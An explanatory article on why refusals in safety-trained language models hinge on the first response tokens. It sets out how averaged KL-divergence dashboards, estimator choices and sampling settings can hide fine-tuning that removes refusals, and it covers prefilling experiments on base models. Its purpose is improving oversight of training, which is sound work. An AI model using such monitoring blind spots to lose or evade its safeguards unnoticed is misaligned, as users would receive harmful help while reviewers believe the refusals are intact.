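# Refusals decided in the first response tokens, and what averaged KL monitoring misses

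## Token-by-token generation, refusals and KL divergence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train the models behind chat products to decline requests for dangerous help, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Many of these models are then trained further to learn a skill or suit a product, and the people training them want to know how far the model has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Whether a low KL divergence means that the refusals have survived depends on how the model generates text and on what the divergence adds up.

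### One token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling routine draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the longer text. The loop stops when the draw is a special end-of-text token. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

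$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before position *t*. The factorisation is exact. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) give the same factorisation in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, with the end-of-text token as one of the factors.

The generation loop never revises a token once it is in the text, and every later distribution depends on that token. If a response opens with "Sorry", each following token comes from a distribution over continuations of an apology, and apologies seldom continue into instructions. The likely continuations are quite different if it opens with "Here". The model can still change course, for example by writing "Here is why I can't help", but it has to continue from the tokens already written.

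*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) tests how much a few tokens can change a model's accuracy in mathematics. The team used Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They generated responses with one model and, wherever the two next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold, drew that token from the other. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, swapping in about 38 tokens per response (just under 4%) raised the original model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's level. Swapping about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. When the team capped the number of swaps and let the first model finish the response alone, the first few swaps already made a measurable difference.

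The team's explanation is that a small local edit sends the generation down a different path, which the main model then follows. It does not claim that early tokens are special in themselves. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader. The work did not involve refusals, so it supports the mechanism but leaves open how strongly the mechanism affects whether a model helps at all.

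### Three models and a refusal

The base model is the pretrained model before any safety training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives an example by prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about state governors, an executive order, a deadline for gambling rules and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages known as post-training, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training teaches the question-and-answer format and the preferred style, and developers also use it to instil refusals.

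Developers measure drift against the reference model, which is the safety-trained model from which further training starts. It is a saved copy of the parameters that stays fixed while training changes another copy. Lambert notes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. A team that resets its reference to a recent checkpoint also resets its measured drift to zero, so any refusals lost before the reset no longer count as a change.

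The further-trained model is the model that fine-tuning produces. According to Lambert, much fine-tuning for applications now starts from released models that have already had extensive post-training, so the starting model commonly has refusals that fine-tuning could remove.

A refusal is a response that declines the request, whether in one flat sentence or with an explanation and an offer of something safer. The model samples it token by token, like any other response, so it has a probability. "The reference model refuses this request" means that nearly all the responses it would generate, perhaps 99 in 100, are refusals. In many safety-trained models, the first five or so tokens largely determine whether the response will be a refusal.

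### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

KL divergence is the sum, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities, weighted by its probability under *P*, the distribution named first. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

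Take one harmful request and sort the possible responses into two outcomes, refusing and complying. Suppose that the reference model refuses with probability 0.99, and that after further training the probability is 0.50. With the further-trained model named first,

$$0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.99} + 0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

and with the reference model named first,

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.50} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.50} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

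Both lines compare the same two models, but reversing their order changes the result by a factor of two and a half. The gap can grow without limit. If the reference model gave compliance a probability of exactly zero, the upper figure would be infinite, while the lower one would be ln 2, about 0.69.

In the reinforcement learning literature, the reverse KL puts the newly trained model first, and the forward KL puts the reference model first. Lambert explains that the reverse KL applies a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. The forward KL is large when the new model gives little probability to something the reference model made likely. A safety-trained reference model rarely complies with a harmful request, so when the new model starts to comply, the reverse KL on that request rises more than the forward KL, as the figures above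 show.

KL divergence reacts far less while compliance is still rare. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that a small average KL can go with large relative changes on low-probability tokens, because KL weights log ratios by probability mass. If the probability of complying rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the reverse KL is about 0.0014 nats, too small for anyone to notice on a training curve. Over a million harmful requests, however, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 100 to 1,000.

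### From tokens to whole responses: the chain rule

The outcomes so far were whole responses sorted into two bins. Two other KL quantities matter for training. The per-token KL is the KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions at one position, given the same preceding text. The sequence KL is the divergence between their distributions over entire responses, and nobody can compute it directly because there are infinitely many possible responses.

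The chain rule connects the two, and Zucchet and Linderman give a full derivation. Call the models *a* and *b*. The probability of a response is a product over positions, so the logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities is a sum over positions. Average that sum over responses sampled from *a*. The term for position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*, so everything after it drops out of the average. Now hold the preceding text fixed and average over the token at *t* alone: what remains is the per-token KL at that position. Hence

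$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a(\cdot \mid x) \parallel b(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim a}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel b(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The sequence KL is the sum over positions of the expected per-token KL, where the preceding text is sampled from the first-named model. This identity is standard information theory, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) traces it to a theorem in Cover and Thomas's textbook. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) notes that the end-of-text token can count as part of the vocabulary, so the identity also holds for responses of different lengths.

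Conditioning on the preceding text has large effects. Suppose the example is extended by one position. The opening token either begins a refusal or begins to comply, with the same probabilities as before. After a refusing opening, the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. After a complying opening, the further-trained model continues to comply with probability 0.9 and backs out with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each option probability 0.5.

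| | Further-trained model first | Reference model first |
|---|---|---|
| KL at position 1 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| KL at position 2 after a complying opening | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| Probability of a complying opening under the first-named model | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Contribution of position 2 | 0.184 | 0.005 |
| Sequence KL (nats) | 1.798 | 0.642 |

After a complying opening, the models clearly disagree, whichever one comes first in the KL divergence. When the reference model comes first, almost none of that disagreement counts toward the total KL, because the reference model hardly ever produces such an opening. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* makes the general point that reversing the order of the models also changes whose text is used for the per-token comparisons.

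Zucchet and Linderman note that when the calculation starts from per-token KLs, any text can supply the contexts for either direction of KL. However, the total is a sequence KL only when the text comes from the first-named model. If a team runs both models over a stored file of old reference responses and puts the further-trained model first, it gets a legitimate comparison of next-token distributions, but on text that the further-trained model might no longer write.

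The chain rule also allows the terms to be very unequal. Suppose the models gave identical next-token distributions at every position after the first, whichever opening was sampled. The sequence KL would then be 1.614 nats for a response of any length, all from position 1, and half the responses to the request would still have changed from refusals to compliance.

Real training runs do produce unequal terms. The Qwen team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2, to compare its models at each position in text from the trained versions. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after one method of reinforcement learning, and at more than 98% after a more conservative one. Average divergence was highest near the start of the response and rose slightly again towards the end, though individual responses had spikes throughout. Supervised fine-tuning,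 which trains a model to imitate given answers, spread the change across many more positions. These are again mathematics models that started from a base model with no safety training, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to refusals.

### Penalty and monitor

KL divergence has two roles in further training that are easy to confuse. One is as a penalty in the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward for a response minus a multiple of the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert describes this as the most popular form of regularisation, present in most implementations as of 2026. The penalty is meant to keep the model from learning to produce text that reads badly but scores well because the reward is imperfect.

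A KL penalty discourages change but does not forbid it. Lambert derives the policy that maximises an objective with such a penalty. Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where *r* is the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For the request that the reference model refuses 99 times in 100, the odds of complying start at 1 to 99. If the reward for complying exceeds the reward for refusing by a fixed margin, the odds become even when that margin is $\beta \ln 99$, or about 4.6 times $\beta$. Amini and colleagues tried weights between 0.01 and 0.1 when training a small model to write positive film reviews. At a weight of 0.1, a reward margin of 0.46 would be enough to raise compliance with that request from 1% to 50%, even with the penalty applied.

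KL divergence used as a monitor does not affect training. It is a figure on a dashboard, which software typically estimates from the sampled tokens and averages over all response tokens in a batch. A team can log it even when training without a KL penalty. One of the Qwen team's two methods had no such penalty, and the next-token distribution still barely changed at most positions.

Lambert reports that researchers watch KL divergence closely because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. There is also some evidence that a low value is reassuring. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of performance on earlier tasks closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model ($R^2 = 0.96$), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. If refusals behaved like those earlier tasks, a flat KL curve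 would suggest that they had changed little too. But a model can forget a task gradually, over many tokens, whereas its response to a harmful request may depend on one or two.

A reviewer who signs off a training run often has little more than the logged KL curve to go on. When the KL is low, the reviewer has to judge whether that means the refusals are intact.

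## Working out what an averaged KL figure can miss

Training software makes a rough estimate of KL at each token from just two log probabilities, then averages these estimates over the batch to get the figure shown on a dashboard. Both steps can reduce how much a lost refusal changes the figure, but averaging usually reduces it far more.

### From two log probabilities to an estimate

The exact per-token KL at one position depends on both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Training code often keeps only the two log probabilities of the sampled token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considers this reasonable when KL is just a diagnostic, as it often is in reinforcement learning. Below, *d* is the reference model's log probability of the sampled token minus that of the current model (the one in training).

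The simplest estimate is $-d$, which Schulman calls k1. Its mean over the current model's samples is the reverse KL by definition, but a single value is negative whenever the reference model gave the token the higher probability. Amini and colleagues warn that this kind of estimate has high variance and can even put the KL between two language models below zero, which is impossible for the true value. Schulman's k3 estimator adds a term that removes the negative values:

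$$k_3 = e^{d} - d - 1$$

The added part, $e^d - 1$, has a mean of zero. To see why, note that $e^d$ is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. Averaging over tokens drawn from the current model weights each ratio by the current model's probability, which cancels the denominator. With $\pi$ for the current model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}\big[e^{d}\big] = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\pi(v)} = \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v) = 1$$

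The mean of k3 is therefore the mean of $-d$, which is the KL. No single k3 value can be negative, because the curve $e^d$ never falls below its tangent line $1 + d$.

The extra term also reduces the noise. Schulman compared estimators on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. A third estimator, $d^2/2$, had an equally low standard deviation in that test but overestimated the KL by 25% when the true value was 0.5.

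Suppose that the first token decides whether a model refuses, and that the reference model refuses with probability 0.99 and the current model with probability 0.05. The k3 value is then 3.56 for a complying opening and 15.81 for a refusing one. Weighted by 0.95 and 0.05, these average 4.18 nats, which is the exact KL. Refusing openings contribute almost a fifth of that, although only one response in twenty has one. The open-source reinforcement learning library verl caps each token's k3 value at 10 for numerical stability, which would lower the expected value here to 3.89.

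### When the samples come from another distribution

The cancellation works only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is still non-negative on tokens from any other source, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

Common sampling settings break the condition. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches *p* and discards the rest. Suppose training has lowered the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.95, with compliance making up the rest. The true KL is 0.041 nats. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler discards the complying opening and every response is a refusal. If the code scores those tokens with the full distribution, k3 averages 0.0009 nats, about a fiftieth of the true value.

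A temperature below 1 has a similar effect because it shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler in the same example draws a complying opening about 3 times in 1,000 instead of 50, and the reading falls to 0.003. These settings hide compliance while it is still rare, when a warning would be most useful. Users who sample at temperature 1 still get a complying opening 5% of the time.

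Scoring the tokens with the truncated distribution does not fix the problem. The mean of $e^d$ is then the share of the reference model's probability that falls on the tokens the sampler kept, so k3 underestimates the KL by one minus that share.

The usual defaults are sound on this point. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of its TRL library, samples at temperature 1 without truncation, and so does verl, according to its *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a table of default settings. Smaller mismatches remain. Hugging Face notes that the fast engines used for generation can give different outputs from the training engines for numerical reasons, even though they are mathematically identical in theory. A team may also take several training steps on one batch, so the later steps score tokens that a slightly older model generated. Hugging Face offers a correction for this that reweights the KL estimate, but leaves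 it off by default.

By default, verl generates validation responses greedily, always taking the most likely token, so running k3 over those responses would not estimate the KL.

### Averaging over the batch

GRPO, the method in Hugging Face's trainer, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. The trainer's default loss adds up a term for every response token in the batch, with any KL penalty included in the term, and divides by the number of tokens. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same default. verl also averages over tokens by default, and PyTorch's own GRPO loss offers this as an option.

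These settings apply to the loss, and the logged KL may be averaged differently. Hugging Face describes its logged KL only as an average "calculated over generated completions", so a team has to check the code to see whether each token or each response counts equally.

Some runs log no KL from the reference model at all. Hugging Face's trainer sets the weight on the KL penalty to zero by default, and with that setting it neither loads the reference model nor logs KL. Both KL penalties in verl are also off by default, although verl's *Config Explanation* says that GRPO users should switch on the one in the loss. The metric that verl logs as "actor/ppo_kl" is easy to mistake for KL from the reference model, but it compares the current model with the recent version whose log probabilities the update started from. It can stay near zero throughout a long run while the model moves steadily away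 from its starting point.

The choice of average makes a large difference when response lengths vary. Suppose that in a batch of 100 responses, the response to one harmful request changes from refusal to compliance, and nothing else changes. That response is 300 tokens long and contributes 4.18 nats of KL.

| How the software combines the tokens | Other responses have 300 tokens | Other responses have 3,000 tokens |
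|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens in the batch | 0.00014 | 0.000014 |
| Mean within each response, then over responses | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| Sum within each response, then mean over responses | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Sample code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* sums the log ratios over each response, as in the bottom row. Two teams could therefore report KL figures for the same batch that differ by a factor of 3,000. With a mean over all tokens, long reasoning responses elsewhere in the batch make a lost refusal even harder to see.

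### The least that a flip can cost

The figure of 4.18 nats came from an example in which one token determines whether the model refuses. It is also a minimum wherever in the response the model decides.

As before, sort all possible responses to one harmful request into refusals and compliances. Let $r_0$ be the probability of a refusal under the reference model and *r* the probability under the current model. Drawing a response amounts to drawing its group and then drawing a response from within that group. The chain rule applies to those two steps just as it applies to successive tokens:

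$$D_{\mathrm{seq}} = D(r \parallel r_0) + r\,D_{\text{refusals}} + (1-r)\,D_{\text{compliances}}$$

$$D(r \parallel r_0) = r\ln\frac{r}{r_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-r_0}$$

The two extra divergences measure how the models differ within each group, for example in how they word a refusal. Neither can be negative, so the sequence KL is at least $D(r \parallel r_0)$. It equals that minimum when only the refusal rate has changed.

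The table gives the minimum KL for a request that the reference model refuses with probability 0.99. The last two columns average it over a 300-token response. The final column also averages over prompts, assuming that one in 100 is harmful and that the model's responses to the other 99 have not changed.

| Current refusal probability | Minimum sequence KL (nats) | Per token, harmful requests only | Per token, 1% harmful |
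|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.90 | 0.144 | 0.00048 | 0.0000048 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.0054 | 0.000054 |
| 0.05 | 4.18 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |

A model that has picked up a slightly different style, perhaps shorter sentences or more headings, might show a KL of 0.02 nats per token. Over 300 tokens that comes to 6 nats, more than the near-total loss of a refusal produces. A team that stopped training whenever the KL on harmful requests passed 0.015 nats per token would stop this harmless run and could miss the dangerous one that lost its refusals. On the mixed batch, the average KL from the style drift is more than 100 times higher than that from the lost refusals.

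Style drift and lost refusals usually happen together. With 0.02 of style drift on every prompt, the flipped refusals raise the average from 0.02 to about 0.02014. Schulman's normal distributions give a rough idea of the noise. If the standard deviation of k3 is 1.4 times the true value and the tokens are independent, the standard error over 30,000 tokens is about 0.00016, slightly more than the flips add. A bigger batch would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't show whether an extra 0.00014 came from lost refusals or from slightly more frequent headings.

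A flip also tends to lengthen the response, which lowers the per-token average. A refusal may take 40 tokens and a full answer 600. Over 600 tokens, the same 4.18 nats average 0.007 per token.

Overturning a more confident refusal takes a larger KL divergence, but the minimum grows only logarithmically as the reference model's probability of complying shrinks. If the reference model complied just once in a million responses, lowering the refusal probability to 0.05 would take at least 12.9 nats. That averages 0.043 nats per token over a 300-token response, or 0.0043 over a 3,000-token reasoning response.

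The bound implies that if the averaged KL on a harmful request is reliably below 0.014 over 300-token responses, the refusal probability on that request cannot have fallen from 0.99 to 0.05. A higher reading is inconclusive, because a change in style alone could produce it. For the mixed batch, the corresponding limit is 0.00014, so a reading of 0.001, which would make the model look almost unchanged, is compatible with the loss of every refusal in the batch.

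### Confident refusals and near ties

Flipping a confident refusal takes a large change, although people sometimes call refusals fragile because "a tiny change" can flip them. Lowering the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.05 takes more than 4 nats of KL, and all of it falls at the first position if the opening token determines whether the model refuses. The averaged figure is small only because hundreds of other tokens dilute it.

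A near tie is different. Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.55 and the current model refuses it with probability 0.45. The minimum cost is

$$0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} + 0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

This change is small even at the position where it happens, about as much as one token of the style drift above contributes. With ordinary sampling, compliance rises only from 45% to 55%. But under greedy decoding, if one refusing and one complying opening share nearly all the probability, the reference model refuses every time and the current model complies every time.

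A flip of this kind can happen at any KL above zero, however small, so no KL limit above zero can guarantee that greedy responses stay the same. For example, moving a refusal probability from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses the greedy output, with a KL of less than 0.00001 nats. Measuring KL at each position doesn't help, because there is no large local divergence to find. A reviewer needs the refusal probability itself to see which requests are close to 50%.

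Greedy evaluation can also mislead in the other direction. If the refusal probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the greedy response is still a refusal, so a greedy test shows no change. But users who sample from the model get a harmful answer 45% of the time. The KL divergence for that shift is at least 1.39 nats, nearly 70 times that of the near tie, which a greedy test would count as a total failure.

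### How small the KL must be to guarantee refusals

So far the argument has run from a change in refusals to its cost in KL. A reviewer with a KL reading needs to go the other way, and Pinsker's inequality does that. It limits how far the probability of any event can differ between two distributions:

$$|r - r_0| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{seq}}}$$

For refusals, the inequality follows from the two-outcome formula. As functions of *r*, $D(r \parallel r_0)$ and its first derivative are both zero at $r = r_0$. The second derivative is $1/(r(1-r))$, which is at least 4, so $D(r \parallel r_0)$ is at least $2(r - r_0)^2$. The sequence KL is at least $D(r \parallel r_0)$, and rearranging gives the inequality.

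The inequality guarantees that the refusal rate changes by at most 5 percentage points only if the sequence KL is at most $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats. Over 300 tokens, that is 0.000017 nats per token. A style drift of 0.02 nats per token is more than a thousand times larger. Once the sequence KL reaches 2 nats, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the inequality no longer limits the change in refusal rate.

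The KL limits used in practice are far looser. An optional controller in verl adjusts the penalty to hold KL near a target, 0.1 by default. The settings table does not give the unit. If 0.1 means nats per response, Pinsker's inequality allows the refusal rate to move by up to 22 percentage points. If it means nats per token, a 300-token response can reach 30 nats, and the inequality no longer limits how far the refusal rate can move.

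The 5-point guarantee is also stricter than many requests need. Pinsker's inequality is close to exact near 50%, where a fall from 0.525 to 0.475 requires 0.005 nats. For a confident refusal, the two-outcome formula shows that a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 requires 0.059 nats, about twelve times as much. A team that has measured the reference model's refusal probability can use that larger figure, but it is still only 0.0002 nats per token, well below ordinary drift in wording. Applying the inequality to the opening tokens alone would leave most of that drift out of the sum.

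The inequality also holds for the average refusal rate over a set of harmful requests, if the KL is averaged over the same requests. In a mixed batch, the harmful requests might account for all of the divergence. If they make up 1% of the prompts, the average sequence KL over the whole batch would have to stay below 0.00005 nats to guarantee that their refusal rate changes by no more than 5 percentage points. That is less than 0.0000002 nats per token, which no team could distinguish from the noise in the k3 estimate.

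### Divergence on other prompts

The guarantee weakens as the harmful share of the batch shrinks, and it disappears when that share is zero. If a run trains only on mathematics problems, the logged KL contains no term for harmful requests. One could define a model that complies with every harmful request but matches the reference model on every mathematics problem, so its KL on those problems would be exactly zero.

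Real training is unlikely to produce exactly that model, because the same parameters handle both kinds of prompt. This is why KL on one task can still help predict what happens on another, as in the work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert describes. But such a correlation doesn't follow from the definition of KL, so it has to be measured in training runs.

The same gap appears when the requests stay the same but the context around them changes. Many developers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The model conditions on it too, so a request with a system prompt and the same request without one are different prompts, each with its own KL.

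Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, deliberately use this difference. They train small reasoning models to be safer with a safety system prompt in place, then evaluate them without it. The prompt makes safe responses more common during training, so the reward has more of them to reinforce. They remove it for evaluation because people who download an open model may not use such a prompt. Their comparison run with GRPO uses the same safety prompt and a KL penalty towards the starting model.

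In the standard GRPO formula, the trained model and the reference model score the response given the same prompt. If that prompt includes the safety instructions, the KL penalty covers only how the models differ with those instructions present. Suppose both models then refuse a harmful request 999 times in 1,000. The KL on that request can be close to zero even if, without the instructions, the trained model now complies or has become much safer. Latif and colleagues, who study how to restore safety, hope for the safer outcome, but they do not test KL as a monitor.

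They contrast their method with earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, who fine-tuned without a safety prompt and added one when the model was in use. A KL measured during that training covers chats without the safety prompt but misses the chats users get, which include it. With either method, the reviewer needs a measurement on harmful requests in the format users will get.

### Decision tokens and the KL penalty

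Dilution weakens KL as a monitor. It matters more whether the KL penalty has a similar weakness, because a penalty that barely restrains the decision to refuse could let training remove refusals. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this question for self-reflection, in which a model checks its own answer and decides whether to keep it or try again, but does not cover refusals.

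Zhao and colleagues divide a response into attempts and decisions. An attempt is a stretch of reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, that ends in a candidate answer. After each attempt, the model decides whether to stop or try again, which the analysis treats as a single action. A KL penalty summed over the response therefore has hundreds of terms for each attempt and one for each decision. The reward is a single number for the whole response and multiplies the learning signal for both attempts and decisions. They conclude that the penalty restricts changes to the attempts much more strongly than changes to the decisions.

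Their experiments fit this account but don't test it directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on examples of reflection, and tested each version on 100 problems at each of several other sizes. The two versions were about equally accurate on three-digit by five-digit problems. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the reinforcement learning version got 34% right and the fine-tuned version got none. The reinforcement learning version still rejected roughly 40–60% of its own wrong answers on unfamiliar sizes, while the fine-tuned version almost stopped rejecting its wrong answers on the harder ones. This shows that reinforcement learning improved the decisions. It doesn't show that the light penalty was the reason, because the main experiments compare only training methods and don't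 vary the penalty.

The argument is also difficult to apply to refusals. A longer response makes a flip a smaller share of a summed KL penalty, but the flip still adds the same amount to the total. Lambert's formula for the best policy under such a penalty doesn't include length either.

The absolute penalty can still be tiny. With a KL weight of 0.001, which is the default in verl and the value Hugging Face gives for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a flip of 4.18 nats reduces the reward by 0.0042. A correct answer in the multiplication experiments received a reward of 1. If training rewards compliance even slightly, a penalty of that size will do little to prevent it.

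The estimator can weaken the penalty further. Comments in verl's code point out that although k3 has the right mean, its gradient does not average to the gradient of the KL it estimates. When k3 is a term in the loss and the samples come from the current model, the average gradient at each position works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k_3\big] = -\sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\nabla\ln\pi(v)$$

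which is the gradient of the forward KL. The dashboard then shows the reverse KL while the penalty pushes against the forward one. For a request that the reference model refuses 99 times in 100, raising compliance from 50% to 51% adds about 0.046 nats to the reverse KL and 0.020 to the forward KL, so the resistance at that point is less than half of what the logged quantity suggests. The forward KL pushes back harder only once refusals have become rare. An option in verl pairs the k3 value with the gradient of $d^2/2$, which does average to the gradient of the reverse KL.

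The position of the decision also matters. In the multiplication experiments, the final decision to stop comes after all the reasoning, so no later tokens can add to its penalty. A refusal decision usually comes at the start. If the software subtracts the penalty from the reward and credits each token with everything that follows, the penalty credited to a complying opening also includes any later divergence. That adds a lot if the reference model would tend to abandon the answer partway through, and almost nothing if it would continue in the same way once the response had begun to comply.

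## Locating the refusal decision in a model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few response tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. The final version (ICLR 2025) includes measurements on Llama-2 and Gemma that support the claim that their alignment is shallow.

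### Stock openings

Qi and colleagues gave two safety-trained models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". One of the Llama refusals is 325 tokens long, but a reader can tell from the first two words that it is a refusal.

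The stock phrase that opens refusals might be a habit of wording, and a model could write it and then help anyway. So uniform openings don't prove that the opening determines whether the model refuses. Testing that requires changing the phrase and seeing what the model writes next.

Qi and colleagues did this with base models. They prefilled the response with the start of a refusal, which means the model had to continue from that text. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished response was harmful.

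| Opening supplied | Unsafe rate, Llama-2-7B base | Unsafe rate, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as the safety-trained versions, which had unsafe rates of 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. Pretraining had evidently taught the base models how to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely, without changing how the model continues from them.

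After the prefix "I cannot", the Llama base model still produced a harmful response about one time in six. Adding "fulfill" cut that to about one in twenty. A response can also be safe without being a refusal, so the refusal rate cannot be calculated from the unsafe rate. The Llama base model gave safe responses to 31% of the instructions without any prefix, probably because base models often drift off the question.

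The experiment shows that a refusing opening usually leads to a safe response. It doesn't test whether a complying opening leads to a harmful response. That test requires prefilling safety-trained models with harmful text.

### Per-token KL on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues also looked for the change inside the safety-trained models. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. Both the safety-trained model and its base model then read the same answer, and at each position *k* the team computed

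$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. For both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training is in the opening tokens.

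At the first position, the models' input contains only the instruction, so the divergence compares how each would begin its response. At position 20, the input also contains 19 tokens of a harmful answer that the safety-trained model would almost never generate. Divergences at these later positions measure how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer that has already begun. The per-position values do not add up to a sequence KL, because the text does not come from the safety-trained model.

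Low values at later positions suggest that the safety-trained model would continue much as the base model does, but they leave more room for recovery than a plot might suggest. Suppose that at every position in a harmful answer the safety-trained model has a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, and the base model a 0.1% chance. If the models agree otherwise, the per-token KL is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

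That would look low next to a peak of one or two nats. Yet over 20 positions, the safety-trained model would break off 64% of the time and the base model 2%. Only generating from the partial answer shows whether a model breaks off.

The early peak may not come only from refusals, because post-training also teaches a chat format and style that affect how a response begins. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, compared harmful requests with ordinary ones. It counted "base-favoured tokens", vocabulary items that the base model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does. The count fell from about 45 in the first few positions to 35 after position 15 on harmful requests, and from about 30 to 25 on ordinary ones. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, line breaks and an end-of-text marker. Some of the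 concentration at the start is therefore unrelated to safety. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the base model was Llama-3.1-8B and the safety-trained one came from the earlier Llama 3 release.

Bach and colleagues also plotted per-token KL for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI. It fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 by position 19, still well above zero. If KL stayed at 0.5 for the rest of a 300-token response, positions 21 to 300 would add about 140 nats and the first 20 at most 36, so most of the total would come from later tokens even though the curve peaks at the start.

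High KL early in a response may also reflect which tokens tend to appear there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates this effect from position by taking each frequent token's average KL and subtracting the average KL at the positions where the token occurs. A large remainder means that the models' predictions differ more at that token than its position would explain. The same subtraction would help a team decide whether its own early peak comes from refusal words or from the opening in general.

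### Why safety training might change mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training data. People write the example responses for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the refusals in the data always start at the first word.

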